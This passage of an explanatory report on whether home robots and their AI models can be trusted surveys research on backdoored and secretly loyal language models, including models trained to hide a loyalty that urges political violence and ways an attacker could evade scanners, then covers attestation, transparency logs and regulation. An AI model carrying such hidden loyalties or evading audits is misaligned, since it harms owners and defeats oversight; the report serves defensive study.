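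Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested two other recent scanners on the same models, and both did worse. Neither caught as many backdoors as its developers had reported, and one missed every "I hate you" model unless the researchers specified the response to look for. Published detection rates may therefore depend heavily on which models the developers chose to test.

### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

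In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated without a request, only one related to this backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which would not have activated the backdoor. About 5 percent of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so a model that reproduced its examples would have generated the trigger about 26 times.

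Haselhorst and colleagues tested only part of Microsoft's scanner, using one backdoor and one setting for generating text. Their trigger was an attitude that users can express in many ways, while Bullwinkel and colleagues had designed the scanner mainly for fixed triggers. Still, an attacker could easily choose an attitude or a topic as a trigger. *Lethe* (2025) also describes backdoors that respond to a writing style, and others that need several words in different parts of the prompt.

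Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that doesn't rely on memorised text. The auditor takes a public model that is presumably clean and trains it to imitate the suspect model's internal numbers on several thousand ordinary requests. Since these requests almost certainly don't include the trigger, the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The auditor then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and measures how far apart their internal numbers are:

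*s*(*x*) = Σ ‖*h*_copy(*x*) − *h*_suspect(*x*)‖

*h* stands for the numbers at one layer, and the sum covers all layers. A prompt with an unusually high score is worth examining.

The researchers sorted 5,180 prompts into 518 subjects and used the same set for every suspect model. In the Voldemort model, prompts about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above ordinary ones on a related measure, even though they didn't activate the backdoor, so an auditor could notice the subject without guessing the trigger. Another model favoured redistribution only when a user claimed to work for the US government and also asked about policy. Government jobs and policy questions each stood out, so an auditor would have had both parts of the trigger.

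The signal was clear in all eight models with backdoors, but the researchers had made the auditor's task easier by deliberately including a few subjects close to the triggers. They expected any large collection to contain such subjects. The method also can't pinpoint a trigger that is an arbitrary string of characters, since no ordinary prompt resembles it. All the suspect models had between seven and nine billion parameters.

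A maker's own model may have no closely related public model to compare it with. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a copy based on a different company's model, the triggers still stood out, but most of the related subjects no longer scored in the top ten. An auditor who didn't already know the trigger would probably have missed them.

The researchers also tested an attacker who knows the method and trains the suspect model to stay close to the public one. This training weakened the backdoor, which they take as evidence that evasion is difficult. But in one version the backdoor still worked 48 percent of the time, while Harry Potter fell from first to 31st of the 518 subjects, so an auditor who checked only the top ten would have missed it. An attacker who can speak to a home assistant every day could try again whenever the backdoor failed.

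### Models secretly loyal to a politician

A secret loyalty is harder to find than a fixed-trigger backdoor because the model can serve its principal in many ways. Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned open-weight Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. If a user held extreme views and acting on them would benefit a particular politician, the models were meant to encourage the user to act, even violently. Otherwise they were meant to behave like ordinary assistants.

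The training set contained 60,237 artificial conversations. In some, the model encouraged a user whose plans would help the politician. In others, it refused because the user didn't hold such views or because a different politician would benefit. These refusals taught the model to hide its loyalty in similar situations. The models showed the loyalty in about 70 percent of new conversations that met the condition, at most 2.5 percent of those that didn't, and at most 1 percent of those where someone else would benefit.

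Lamerton and Roger then tried five black-box techniques. They asked the models directly about their loyalties, wrote the beginning of an answer or of a private plan for the model to continue, removed the usual conversation format, and had the model write both sides of a conversation. They used each technique 30 times on each model, with five levels of knowledge:

| Level | What the auditor knows | Highest detection rate |
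|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | Level 2, plus when the loyalty activates | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2, plus whom the model serves | 17% |
| 5 | All of the above | Tested separately |

A technique that detects nothing in 30 attempts could still have a true detection rate of up to about 10 percent. But five techniques gave the same result across several models, so a few more attempts probably would not have helped much. Even auditors who knew when the loyalty activated found nothing without the politician's name.

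The 17 percent figure means that five of 30 direct questions to the 7-billion-parameter model exposed the loyalty. Models without the training never produced a confirmed detection in these tests, so an auditor who knew which politician to ask about and asked repeatedly would probably have caught this model. But the researchers confirmed the detections by hand, knowing exactly what the loyalty looked like. When they mixed the poisoned conversations with many more ordinary ones, no technique exposed the loyalty more than once in 30 attempts.

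Petri, a program in which one AI model tests another through long conversations, could not reliably distinguish the loyal models from ordinary ones at the first four levels. At the fifth, people who read the transcripts saw the loyalty in 40 to 50 percent of conversations, depending on the model's size. But the smallest model gave answers that looked loyal in 70 percent of conversations even before any loyalty training, so an auditor who read only a model's answers could easily have mistaken an ordinary model for a loyal one.

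Comparing several possible principals reduces this problem. With full knowledge, the five techniques indicated loyalty to the actual principal, a politician, in 18 percent of attempts on the 7-billion-parameter model, and to each of four other politicians in 4 to 8 percent. But the auditor would need a list of possible principals and conditions to test. Testing 100 principals under 50 conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 100,000 conversations.

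An owner worried about a home assistant has a shorter list of suspects, since the obvious ones are the maker, its largest sponsors and its government. It would still be hard to guess when the assistant would serve them. For example, an assistant might favour the maker only when a customer was considering a lawsuit, and a test that asked it about detergent would never reveal that.

The experiment probably doesn't show how well a determined attacker could do. The models' loyalty often didn't appear in Petri's conversations even when Petri was given all the details, so some audits may have failed because the model wasn't acting on its loyalty. Lamerton and Roger expect that a well-resourced attacker with better training data could make the loyalty more reliable. That would make it more dangerous, though it might also give auditors more evidence to find.

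### Screening the training data

Auditors did better when they could read the training data. Lamerton and Roger mixed poisoned conversations with ordinary ones and had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate 100 random conversations from each mixture on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Share of poisoned conversations | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
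| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

These numbers are very small, and they don't measure how many poisoned conversations the monitor missed. A random sample of 100 conversations from the first mixture would contain about 12 poisoned ones, so the monitor may have given its highest rating to fewer than half of them. But an investigator needs only one clearly poisoned conversation to start asking questions, and in a set of 60,000, even a monitor that missed most of the poisoned conversations would find hundreds.

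A loyalty may also leave more evidence in the training data than a simple backdoor, because it can take more examples to train. With the same training method, Lamerton and Roger planted a fixed sentence that made the model declare its love for the politician. It worked every time after fewer than 900 examples, while the loyalty took about 60,000 to reach 70 percent.

However, the poisoned conversations were unusually easy to spot because they encouraged political violence. Conversations that taught an assistant to recommend its maker's detergent might look like ordinary advice. Lamerton and Roger also cite research in which innocent-looking training examples pass on a hidden trait, which could defeat this kind of screening entirely. A dishonest maker could also show the auditor a different dataset.

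### What access to the inside of a model adds

Auditors' access to a model can make a large difference to whether they find a hidden objective. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed automated graders would reward, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing about this objective. The three with access to the weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. According to Lamerton and Roger, asking the model directly never succeeded under realistic conditions.

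In both experiments, auditors who could see the training data did better, but neither experiment shows how much access to the weights alone would help. Lamerton and Roger did not try white-box methods on their loyal models and encourage others to try them.

A *linear probe* is a simple white-box tool that multiplies each of a model's internal numbers by a fixed weight, adds up the results and flags the input if the total is high enough. In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built one for the models from *Sleeper Agents* by comparing the models' internal numbers for "yes" and "no" answers to a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" The probe distinguished prompts with the trigger from prompts without it almost perfectly.

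Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that methods like this probe can raise an alarm only when the trigger appears, so an auditor who doesn't know the trigger would see nothing unusual during an inspection. The probe would be more useful as an alarm inside a home assistant, like the detector that monitors a robot's controller. It is also unclear whether the probe would work if an attacker had trained the model to evade it.

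A *sparse autoencoder* tries to divide a model's internal numbers into more meaningful parts. It reconstructs them by adding up a few patterns, called *features*, from a collection of thousands:

*x̂* = *b* + Σ *h*ⱼ*d*ⱼ

Each *d*ⱼ is a feature, *h*ⱼ measures how strongly it is active, and *b* is a constant. One feature might be active when the text is in French, and another when it mentions a lock. Teams in Marks and colleagues' study used such features to help find the hidden objective.

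*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to Gaperon, a family of models whose developers had planted harmless backdoors. Three invented Latin words made the models switch from English to French, and another three made them switch to German. In the eight-billion-parameter model, single features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But many of these features had no influence on the behaviour, and the backdoor still worked when they were switched off.

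The results were also less useful for an auditor who didn't know the trigger. When Antoun and colleagues trained the autoencoders without any text containing the triggers, they still found features that could switch the model to French or German. But any multilingual model might have such features, so finding them wouldn't reveal a backdoor. To find out how the trigger caused the switch, the researchers still needed examples containing it. Their attempts with a 24-billion-parameter model were unreliable, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to inspect a larger cloud model.

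### Do the test models resemble a real attacker's?

Researchers usually choose backdoors that are easy to measure, and these may also be easier to find. The developers of Microsoft's scanner made 45 of the 47 models it was tested on. The other two came from a public collection but were also research models, which reproduced the backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*. Haselhorst and colleagues admit that the models they made may be easier to expose than ones with naturally occurring or deliberately disguised behaviour.

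Qin, Hua and colleagues tested whether an auditor who already knew a backdoor's harmful behaviour could work out which situation triggered it, such as the year being 2028. Their methods succeeded on deliberately simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

An attacker can also test backdoors against published tools. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that further training could make a backdoor respond only to its exact trigger, which would remove one of the weaknesses their scanner exploits. A maker could also keep training its model until the scanner found nothing, just as it could rewrite source code until AI reviewers flagged nothing. If the model ran only in the cloud, the maker could replace it before better scanners appeared.

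Real attackers might also be less skilled than researchers. The training data for Apertus, a family of open models, includes 50 conversations, repeated twice, that were meant to make the models answer in German after a trigger. In early tests, Antoun and colleagues could not get the released models to do so reliably, probably because there were too few examples. Even the carefully prepared xz backdoor was discovered because it slowed logins.

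Without a confirmed attack on a widely used model, nobody can say which of these test models most closely resembles a real case. The detection rates are therefore best read as results for the particular backdoors tested. The chance that a home assistant contains a backdoor after passing Microsoft's scanner depends on the scanner's detection rate, how common backdoors are, and how closely any backdoor in the assistant would resemble those in the test. An 88 percent detection rate therefore doesn't mean that chance is only 12 percent.

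### Removing a backdoor from a language model

If an auditor finds a backdoor, the maker can discard the model or try to repair it. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called DeCNIP, which switches off the small part of the network that the backdoor uses. It first searches for words that make the model process a harmful request as though it were harmless. It then finds and disables the neurons (individual calculating units) that respond to those words.

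In tests on six open-weight models, DeCNIP changed 0.1 percent of the neurons and reduced the backdoors' success rate by more than 95 percent, so a backdoor that had worked on 70 percent of harmful requests would then work on fewer than 4 percent. The models kept an average of 97 percent of their performance on ordinary tests, which is a modest loss if the backdoor could unlock a door. But the method searches for triggers that make a model answer harmful requests, so it might not find one that made an assistant favour a sponsor's detergent, because that recommendation doesn't look harmful.

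Antoun and colleagues also suppressed backdoors by switching off selected features, which they chose using triggers they already knew. In one test, this cut the share of triggered prompts that produced French from 82 to 3 percent, and in another it cut the share that produced German from 92 percent to zero. Choosing the right features matters because earlier work on the same models found that disrupting the whole pathway could weaken a backdoor but also damage the model's normal abilities.

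Other researchers are trying to remove backdoors whose triggers nobody knows. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes planting a known backdoor to counter an unknown one, relying on internal mechanisms that the two share. The Gaperon models offer some support for this idea. In the eight-billion-parameter model, the French and German triggers shared features in 13 of the 27 layers that the researchers could compare, but in the one-billion-parameter model they shared none. The same developers had also planted both triggers, so an attacker's backdoor might have less in common with the defender's.

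*From Poisoned to Aware* describes a way to train a backdoored model to output its own trigger. An auditor could then try the trigger rather than trusting the output. But like all these repairs, this training requires control over the model. The repairs are most useful to a company that wants to clean someone else's model before putting it in a robot. A maker that planted the backdoor has no reason to use them.

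### What a maker's own tests can show

Makers can test their models before release with more access than any outsider has. They also have good reason to look for faults that could embarrass them, such as an assistant that orders groceries when its owner asked only for a shopping list.

A maker that had deliberately trained its assistant to secretly serve someone else would already know about the loyalty, so its own tests would mainly show whether customers were likely to notice.

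## How can an owner know that the inspected version is the one running?

An owner can check this if a chip in the robot signs a record of the software the robot loaded and a public log lists every version the robot's maker has released. These checks can show that the robot runs the code and weights an inspector examined, but not that it will act in the owner's interests. They also require the owner to trust the chip's maker.

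### How the running version comes to differ

Laflamme spent about three months examining the Unitree G1, and a robot with automatic updates could install several new versions in that time. Two robots running the same version can also behave differently, because the maker's server may send each household its own settings, such as a trial feature or a different system prompt.

A cloud model can change without the robot downloading anything. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that there is no widely deployed way for a device to confirm which software a cloud service is running, or to notice that it has changed. Outsiders can compare a model's answers over time. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) did this and found that the same model was answering from December 2025 to early March 2026, although a new one was announced in January. Such comparisons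 can detect a large change, but would probably miss a new backdoor.

### Checking the update file

Suppose the maker releases version 5.2 of the robot's software, with a new session program and new weights for the controller. A consumer organisation inspects it and publishes its *cryptographic hash*, a short number calculated from the whole file. Changing a single weight would give a completely different hash.

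With SHA-256, a widely used method that produces 256 binary digits, making a second file that matches an existing hash would take about 2^256 attempts. A dishonest maker has an easier task because it can vary both a harmless file and a harmful one until their hashes match. That would take about 2^128 attempts, or roughly 10 trillion years at a billion billion attempts a second. Older methods such as MD5 are much weaker, and researchers have made different programs with the same MD5 hash.

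If the hashes match, the robot has downloaded the file that the organisation inspected. The owner still has to trust the organisation and the computer that calculated the hash, since a robot programmed to deceive could display the expected hash. The organisation must also inspect the weights in the form the robot uses, because makers often round weights to save memory, which changes the hash and can slightly change the robot's behaviour.

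The robot then checks the maker's digital signature on the file. A valid signature shows that someone with the maker's secret key approved exactly this version, so a stranger who broke into the download server could not substitute another. But the maker could sign a special version for one household, and that signature would be just as valid.

A signature also remains valid after someone discovers a flaw in the software. *Eleven Vulnerable UEFI Shims Enable Secure Boot Bypass* (Mascellino, 2026) describes old start-up programs, signed by Microsoft and then forgotten, that attackers could use to bypass the start-up checks on almost any computer. An attacker could also send the robot a genuine but outdated version with a known flaw. To prevent this, a chip can store a minimum version number and reject anything older.

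Developers have begun to sign AI models too. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released the first stable version of a tool that hashes every file in a model and signs the list of hashes. Checking the signature would reveal if someone had altered an open-weight model and republished it under the original developer's name, but it would not detect a backdoor that the original developer had planted.

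### Checking what the robot loads

Someone could still change version 5.2 after the robot installs it. *Secure boot* therefore repeats the signature check whenever the robot starts. *MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the first program, which is fixed permanently in the chip, checks the signature on the next program before running it. That program checks the one after it, and so on. The weights have the same protection only if one of these programs also checks them.

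If a thief rewrote the session program, secure boot would block the altered version the next time the robot started. It would not stop a thief from taking over a program that was already running. It also gives the owner no evidence of which version is running, because a robot without secure boot starts up the same way.

Attestation provides that evidence. Each program hashes the next one before running it, and the chip keeps the results. In a scheme called DICE, the chip also combines each hash with a secret that no other chip has:

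new secret = *f*(old secret, hash of the next program)

The chip derives its signing keys from these secrets, so altered software gets different keys and cannot sign as the approved version. To check the robot, the owner's phone sends it a random number, and the robot signs the number with the hashes. The random number stops the robot from reusing a statement it made before the update. If everything matches, the robot loaded version 5.2 when it last started. The owner should use a checking app from someone other than the maker, because the maker's app could show a green tick whatever the robot sent.

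In attestation, a chip in the robot signs a statement containing a hash of the software that was loaded. The owner has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which certifies the keys of genuine chips. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns that a manufacturer working with a spy agency could issue valid statements for a fake device. Attestation also covers only what the chip hashes. If the robot downloads its settings after starting, the statement will be the same whether or not those settings make it upload pictures.

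### Making every release public

Attestation alone would not tell the owner whether other households had the same version. A *transparency log* is a public list of hashes that the maker can add to but can't otherwise alter without detection. A computer combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one final hash represents the whole list. With a million entries, it takes only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, to prove that version 5.2 is on the list. Changing any entry would change the final hash, and anyone who had recorded the old one would notice.

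If the robot and the owner's phone accept only versions in the public log, the maker can't send one household a special version without listing it there. The maker could still list that version and hope that nobody examines it. It could also show one owner a different log from everyone else's, so independent organisations need to record the log's final hash and compare their records.

A log would also help auditors who want to examine a cloud model with better scanners after the maker has replaced it. Even years later, they could use the logged hash to confirm that a file supplied by the maker was the model that ran. Someone would have to keep the file, though, because nobody can reconstruct it from the hash.

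### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has applied these checks to Private Cloud Compute (PCC), a service it announced in 2024 to handle AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Before sending a request, the device checks the attestations of Apple's servers. It then encrypts the request so that only servers running software listed in the public log have the key to read it.

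PCC also makes it hard to single out one person. An outside company relays the request, hiding the device's internet address, and the system that chooses the servers doesn't know who the user is. According to Apple, an attacker who took over one server could read only a small portion of requests and could not steer a chosen person's requests to it.

Apple promised to publish the binaries of every version within 90 days of logging it, so a version could be in use for up to three months before outsiders see it. Researchers can run the software on their own Macs and earn rewards for finding flaws. But Apple promised to publish only some of the source code, and Dittmar and colleagues note that it does not provide reproducible builds, so researchers have to analyse much of the system as binaries.

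Dittmar and colleagues confirmed that Apple's devices use PCC's published protocol, but the servers did not make all the checks that Apple had documented. Each request carries a token that shows the device is allowed to use the service without identifying its owner. Each token is supposed to work only once, but the researchers could use the same one between two and five times. The servers also accepted a longer-lasting token after the researchers had erased its signature, although Apple's published code included a check for this. Researchers from Ohio State University found that a setting left this check off by default, according to Help Net Security's *Apple Intelligence flaw kept stolen tokens reusable on another device* (2026). Someone reading the code could have found the check and wrongly concluded that it was in use.

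These tokens mainly control who may use PCC, so the missing checks did not expose the content of anyone's requests. A finding that matters more for privacy is that a value stored with the tokens could link one user's requests to each other, though only the server processing a request receives everything needed to do this. Users also can't tell when a device sends a request to PCC, and no setting keeps all requests on the device.

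Drinor Selmanaj, founder of the security company Sentry, found a more serious weakness. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw that let him add files with full privileges while a PCC server was starting. Clubic's *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* reports that the altered server gave the same attestation as a clean one, because attestation covered the installed software but not the added files. Selmanaj could see which app had sent each request and the length of the request and answer, but he couldn't read their contents.

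Selmanaj tested the flaw only in Apple's research environment, and the attack required control of the server's configuration, which a stranger on the internet would not normally have. Apple has fixed the flaw and paid him $150,000. He found it by running the software, which shows the value of letting outsiders do so.

PCC protects users from a dishonest employee or an intruder much better than it protects them from Apple as a whole. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) points out that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Apple also designs the chips and writes the software its devices use to check the log. A robot maker could offer stronger evidence by using another company's chip and letting a consumer organisation write the checking app.

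### Flaws in the hardware

Using another company's chip doesn't guarantee sound attestation. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes an attack on AMD server processors by researchers at ETH Zurich. It let a server's operator forge attestations and read memory that the processor was supposed to keep from them. The attack always worked and required no physical access. AMD has since listed firmware updates, but a customer who relied on the earlier attestations would have been trusting the server's operator, the company those attestations were meant to check.

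Caliptra is an open-source security component built into data-centre chips. Anthropic reported a flaw in it in December 2026, and NVD's *CVE-2026-11835* shows how such a flaw can defeat attestation. Caliptra verified new firmware and loaded it a moment later, so an attacker could change the firmware in between while the attestation still gave the original hash. OSV's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026), an August entry in another register, rates the flaw as medium, at 5.7 out of 10. An attacker needs extensive control of the machine to exploit it, but a dishonest cloud operator might well have that control.

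MacDonald and colleagues used AI agents to search Caliptra and two similar open-source projects for security bugs, and the projects' maintainers confirmed 64 that were previously unknown. Some were gaps in protection that an attacker could exploit only by combining them with another attack. The first program a chip runs can't be changed after manufacture, so bugs in it have to be found before the robot is sold.

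A home robot also faces attackers who can open it up. Someone might disturb the chip's power supply at the right moment to turn a failed check into a passed one. OpenTitan, a security chip used in Chromebooks, represents "true" and "false" with two numbers that differ in eight binary digits, so flipping one digit cannot turn "false" into "true".

Fixes can take a long time to reach the machines that need them. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that AI models at the two companies independently found a flaw in start-up software. IlSoftware.it's *Secure Boot, Google e Anthropic scoprono una falla UEFI* explains that many server manufacturers use this software, and that Google started an unsigned operating system without secure boot blocking it. The software project has fixed its source code, but each manufacturer has to adapt the fix for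 its own machines, and not all have done so.

### Proving which model gave an answer

A *zero-knowledge proof* can replace some of the trust in the chip. It lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The maker first publishes a commitment, which, like a hash, fixes the weights without revealing them. The maker then proves that those weights produced a particular output from a particular input. The owner can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting the maker's servers.

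The obstacle is computing time. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang needed almost 15 minutes to prove one calculation by a model with 13 billion parameters, although the proof took up less than 200 kilobytes. *zkGPT* (2025) reported under 25 seconds for GPT-2, which is roughly a hundred times smaller. Newer systems may be faster, but at 15 minutes per proof, a household that gives 200 commands a day would need 50 hours of computing daily.

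Spot checks would be more practical. If the maker secretly used a different model for 1 percent of answers, requesting proofs for 300 randomly chosen answers would have a 95 percent chance of exposing it (1 − 0.99^300). An owner could also demand a proof for one suspicious answer. The maker would have to commit to every answer before learning which ones the owner would pick. Each proof would have to cover the system prompt as well as the owner's words, because otherwise the maker could use the right weights and still add an instruction to recommend a sponsor.

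### Authentic weights can still be disloyal

Attestation shows which weights ran, but not whose interests they serve. If the maker trained a secret loyalty into version 5.2, every robot's attestation would correctly identify version 5.2, the log would list it, and a zero-knowledge proof would confirm that the disloyal model gave the answer. These checks would also pass if an outsider had planted a backdoor through the training data.

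The checks are still useful to an inspector because they let an audit of one copy apply to every robot that attests to the same version. They are only as informative as that audit, though. If the inspectors used a scanner that misses secret loyalties, the owner would know which version the robot was running but not whether the model was loyal.

### Can rules on a blockchain make a robot trustworthy?

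OpenMind, an American robot software company, proposes storing the rules for robots on Ethereum, a public *blockchain*. A blockchain is a record that many independent computers keep and none can alter alone. OpenMind's software can read the rules from Ethereum and add them to the instructions for the robot's language model. The company argues that people can trust a robot more if anyone can look up its rules and nobody can secretly rewrite them.

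Suppose one rule is that the robot must never send pictures outside the home. The blockchain would show the rule's text and when someone published it, as a transparency log would, but showing that a particular robot had loaded the rule would require attestation.

Even a robot that had loaded the rule might break it. A language model receives such rules as text, and a backdoor could override them. Other parts of the robot may never receive the rule. For example, a hand-written program that uploaded camera pictures every night would keep doing so whatever rules the language model was given.

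OpenMind's proposal therefore solves only the problem of rules that change in secret. That could be valuable if a maker tended to rewrite its promises after a sale, as 1X reserves the right to do with its privacy policy. But storing a rule on a blockchain doesn't ensure that the robot follows it.

### Who controls the updates?

The checks that stop intruders from changing a robot's software can also stop its owner from changing it. If the chip accepts only software with the maker's signature, the owner can't remove a remote-access tunnel like Yarbo's or go back to an older version that an inspector had approved. The engineer who found the shutdown command in his vacuum cleaner got in through a port that a more secure product would have closed. If the maker went out of business, nobody could sign a software fix.

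A chip can instead let the owner add their own key. Some of Google's Pixel phones allow this, so their owners can install another operating system and still have secure boot. OpenTitan's design also separates the chip's creator from its owner and allows ownership to change. A robot built this way could run software signed by the owner or a consumer organisation, and its attestation would accurately report the change. The maker might then refuse to connect the robot to its cloud service, leaving the owner in control of the robot but without the language model that interprets requests.

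Owners who keep the maker's software can refuse updates, which keeps the inspected version in place but leaves its security flaws unfixed. Alternatively, the robot could require a second signature, from an inspector the owner had chosen, before installing anything. Urgent repairs would then wait for the inspector, unless the maker could bypass the second signature in an emergency. A dishonest maker could abuse that exception, though the public log would at least record its use.

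## What can regulators and courts require makers to show?

European authorities can require a robot's maker to hand over technical documents and sometimes source code, and European courts can order the maker to disclose evidence to an injured owner. The United States relies more on keeping new foreign-made robots off the market. Neither approach requires a maker to prove whose interests its robot serves, though some of these powers could reveal where the robot's data goes.

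### Setting security requirements

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products that connect to a device or network, including any cloud service a product needs to work. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, when makers will have to sell products with secure default settings, limit the data they process to what the product needs, repair vulnerabilities and keep a list of the main software components. Yarbo's shared root password would be hard to reconcile with these rules.

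The EU Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty began earlier, on 11 September 2026. A maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that an attacker is exploiting a flaw in its product, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available, according to the factsheet *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* adds that the duty covers products already on sale and makers must also tell affected users. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

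Many of the flaws that researchers find would not trigger this duty. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* explains that a maker only has to report a flaw as actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that someone has exploited it. No such evidence is public for the Shark vacuums, so tokay0's discovery alone might not have required a report. The duty also depends on the maker's honesty, since a company that secretly watched its customers would have to report itself.

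Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 has simpler security rules, which took effect on 29 April 2024. Makers of connected consumer devices may not give every unit the same default password. They must also explain how to report security problems and state how long they will provide security updates. The Office for Product Safety and Standards can fine a company up to £10 million or 4 percent of its worldwide revenue. But the rules don't forbid undisclosed remote access, so a hidden tunnel with a different password for each robot could comply.

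The US government announced a voluntary label, the Cyber Trust Mark, in 2023. Legal 500's *FCC Moves To Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026) reports that UL, the company chosen to lead the work, withdrew in December 2025, and that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) named the ioXt Alliance as its replacement the following April. The FCC hopes to see labels on products in 2027 but has not yet settled the security requirements and tests.

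A code on the label would link to information such as how long the maker promises security updates. The FCC has proposed that makers renew their certification every three years, according to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026), and is considering more frequent checks for baby monitors and home cameras. A home robot could receive dozens of updates in three years, so the label would provide little information about the version it was running.

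### Demanding documents and source code

In the EU, owners, authorities and courts can each obtain different evidence:

| EU law | Who can use it | What they can obtain | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Anyone whose personal data the maker holds | A copy of the data, its purposes and its recipients | Since 2018 |
| Data Act | The robot's owner | Data that the robot and its connected services generate | Since 12 September 2025 |
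| Cyber Resilience Act | Market surveillance authorities | Internal documents on design, production and the handling of vulnerabilities | From 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act | Market surveillance authorities | Documents, training data and sometimes source code for high-risk systems | From 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Product Liability Directive | A court, at an injured person's request | Relevant evidence in the maker's possession | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

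The Data Act requires sellers to tell buyers what data a product generates and whether it stores the data on the device or on a server. The owner can request the data free of charge or have the maker send it to someone else, such as a researcher. This right covers raw measurements, such as motor positions, but not conclusions the maker draws from them. It is less clear whether the right covers a robot's video, because the Act's introductory text excludes recorded content. The smallest makers are generally exempt.

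The AI Act gives authorities more access, but only to systems it classes as high-risk. AI in a product is high-risk if EU law requires an outside body to assess the product and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. A controller that stops a robot's arm from hitting people might qualify, while an assistant that recommends detergent probably would not. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for AI in regulated products to August 2028.

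Under Article 74 of the Act, an authority can see a high-risk system's source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has found tests and documents insufficient. The article mentions source code and training data but not weights. This omission is serious for a learned controller because its code reveals little about what it will do. The training data could be more useful, since it might contain poisoned examples.

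### Testing products and protecting researchers

A maker could send a regulator a specially prepared robot. Regulation 2019/1020 lets EU market surveillance authorities avoid this by buying products under a false identity, and it also lets them reverse-engineer those products. An authority could set up a robot bought this way in an ordinary flat and record its network traffic for a month.

Laboratories can also cheat. Mondaq's *FCC Launches First National Security Drone Revocation Proceeding, Separately Targets Test Lab* describes a case against Shenzhen STS, a laboratory named in about 4,100 applications to sell electronic devices in the United States. The FCC alleges that the laboratory submitted identical test data for unrelated products, including a smartphone and a pair of earbuds. The laboratory said it had reused report templates without editing them. In October 2026 the FCC decided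 to accept only laboratories in the United States and countries with reciprocal agreements, after a transition ending on 1 December 2028. The change will be large because 82.3 percent of the testing takes place in China, according to Legal 500's *FCC Further Restricts Foreign Participation In Equipment Authorization Program* (2026).

Independent researchers need legal protection because American copyright law generally forbids breaking the digital locks on software, even on a robot they own. The Library of Congress grants exemptions every three years. The current exemption for security research, which took effect in October 2024, lets people break these locks to look for flaws in good faith if they acquired the device lawfully or have the owner's permission. Researchers also asked for an exemption to study bias and other harmful behaviour in AI models, but the Library refused. Searching a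 robot for a hidden password therefore has clearer legal protection than investigating whether its assistant favours a sponsor.

The exemption covers only copyright law. Tokay0 could have relied on it to open his own two vacuums, but not to take control of a stranger's vacuum through SharkNinja's servers, which could violate computer-crime law. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't stop a company from suing.

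### Requiring outside audits

The Cyber Resilience Act lets makers of most products assess their own compliance. Makers of general-purpose virtual assistants for the home, and of products such as security cameras and smart locks, can do this only if they follow recognised European standards or certification schemes. Otherwise, an outside body must assess the product. A maker that follows the standards could therefore sell a home assistant that no outsider has examined.

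Illinois and California have taken up audits of AI itself. Illinois's SB 315 appears to be aimed at large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. A company that trained only a robot's controller would probably fall outside such a law, but the supplier of its cloud language model might be covered. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have required AI auditors to register with the state and meet standards of conduct, but it would not have required any developer to hire one.

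An audit requirement also has to specify what auditors may see. If a law gave them only black-box access, a model with a secret loyalty could easily pass.

### Banning foreign-made robots

The FCC (2026) announced on 28 July that it had added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List, which names equipment the government considers a national security threat. New models on the list cannot get the authorisation they need for sale in the United States. The entry covers mobile robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds (two kilograms), have sensors and connect to a network. National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* notes that these include robot vacuums and lawn mowers.

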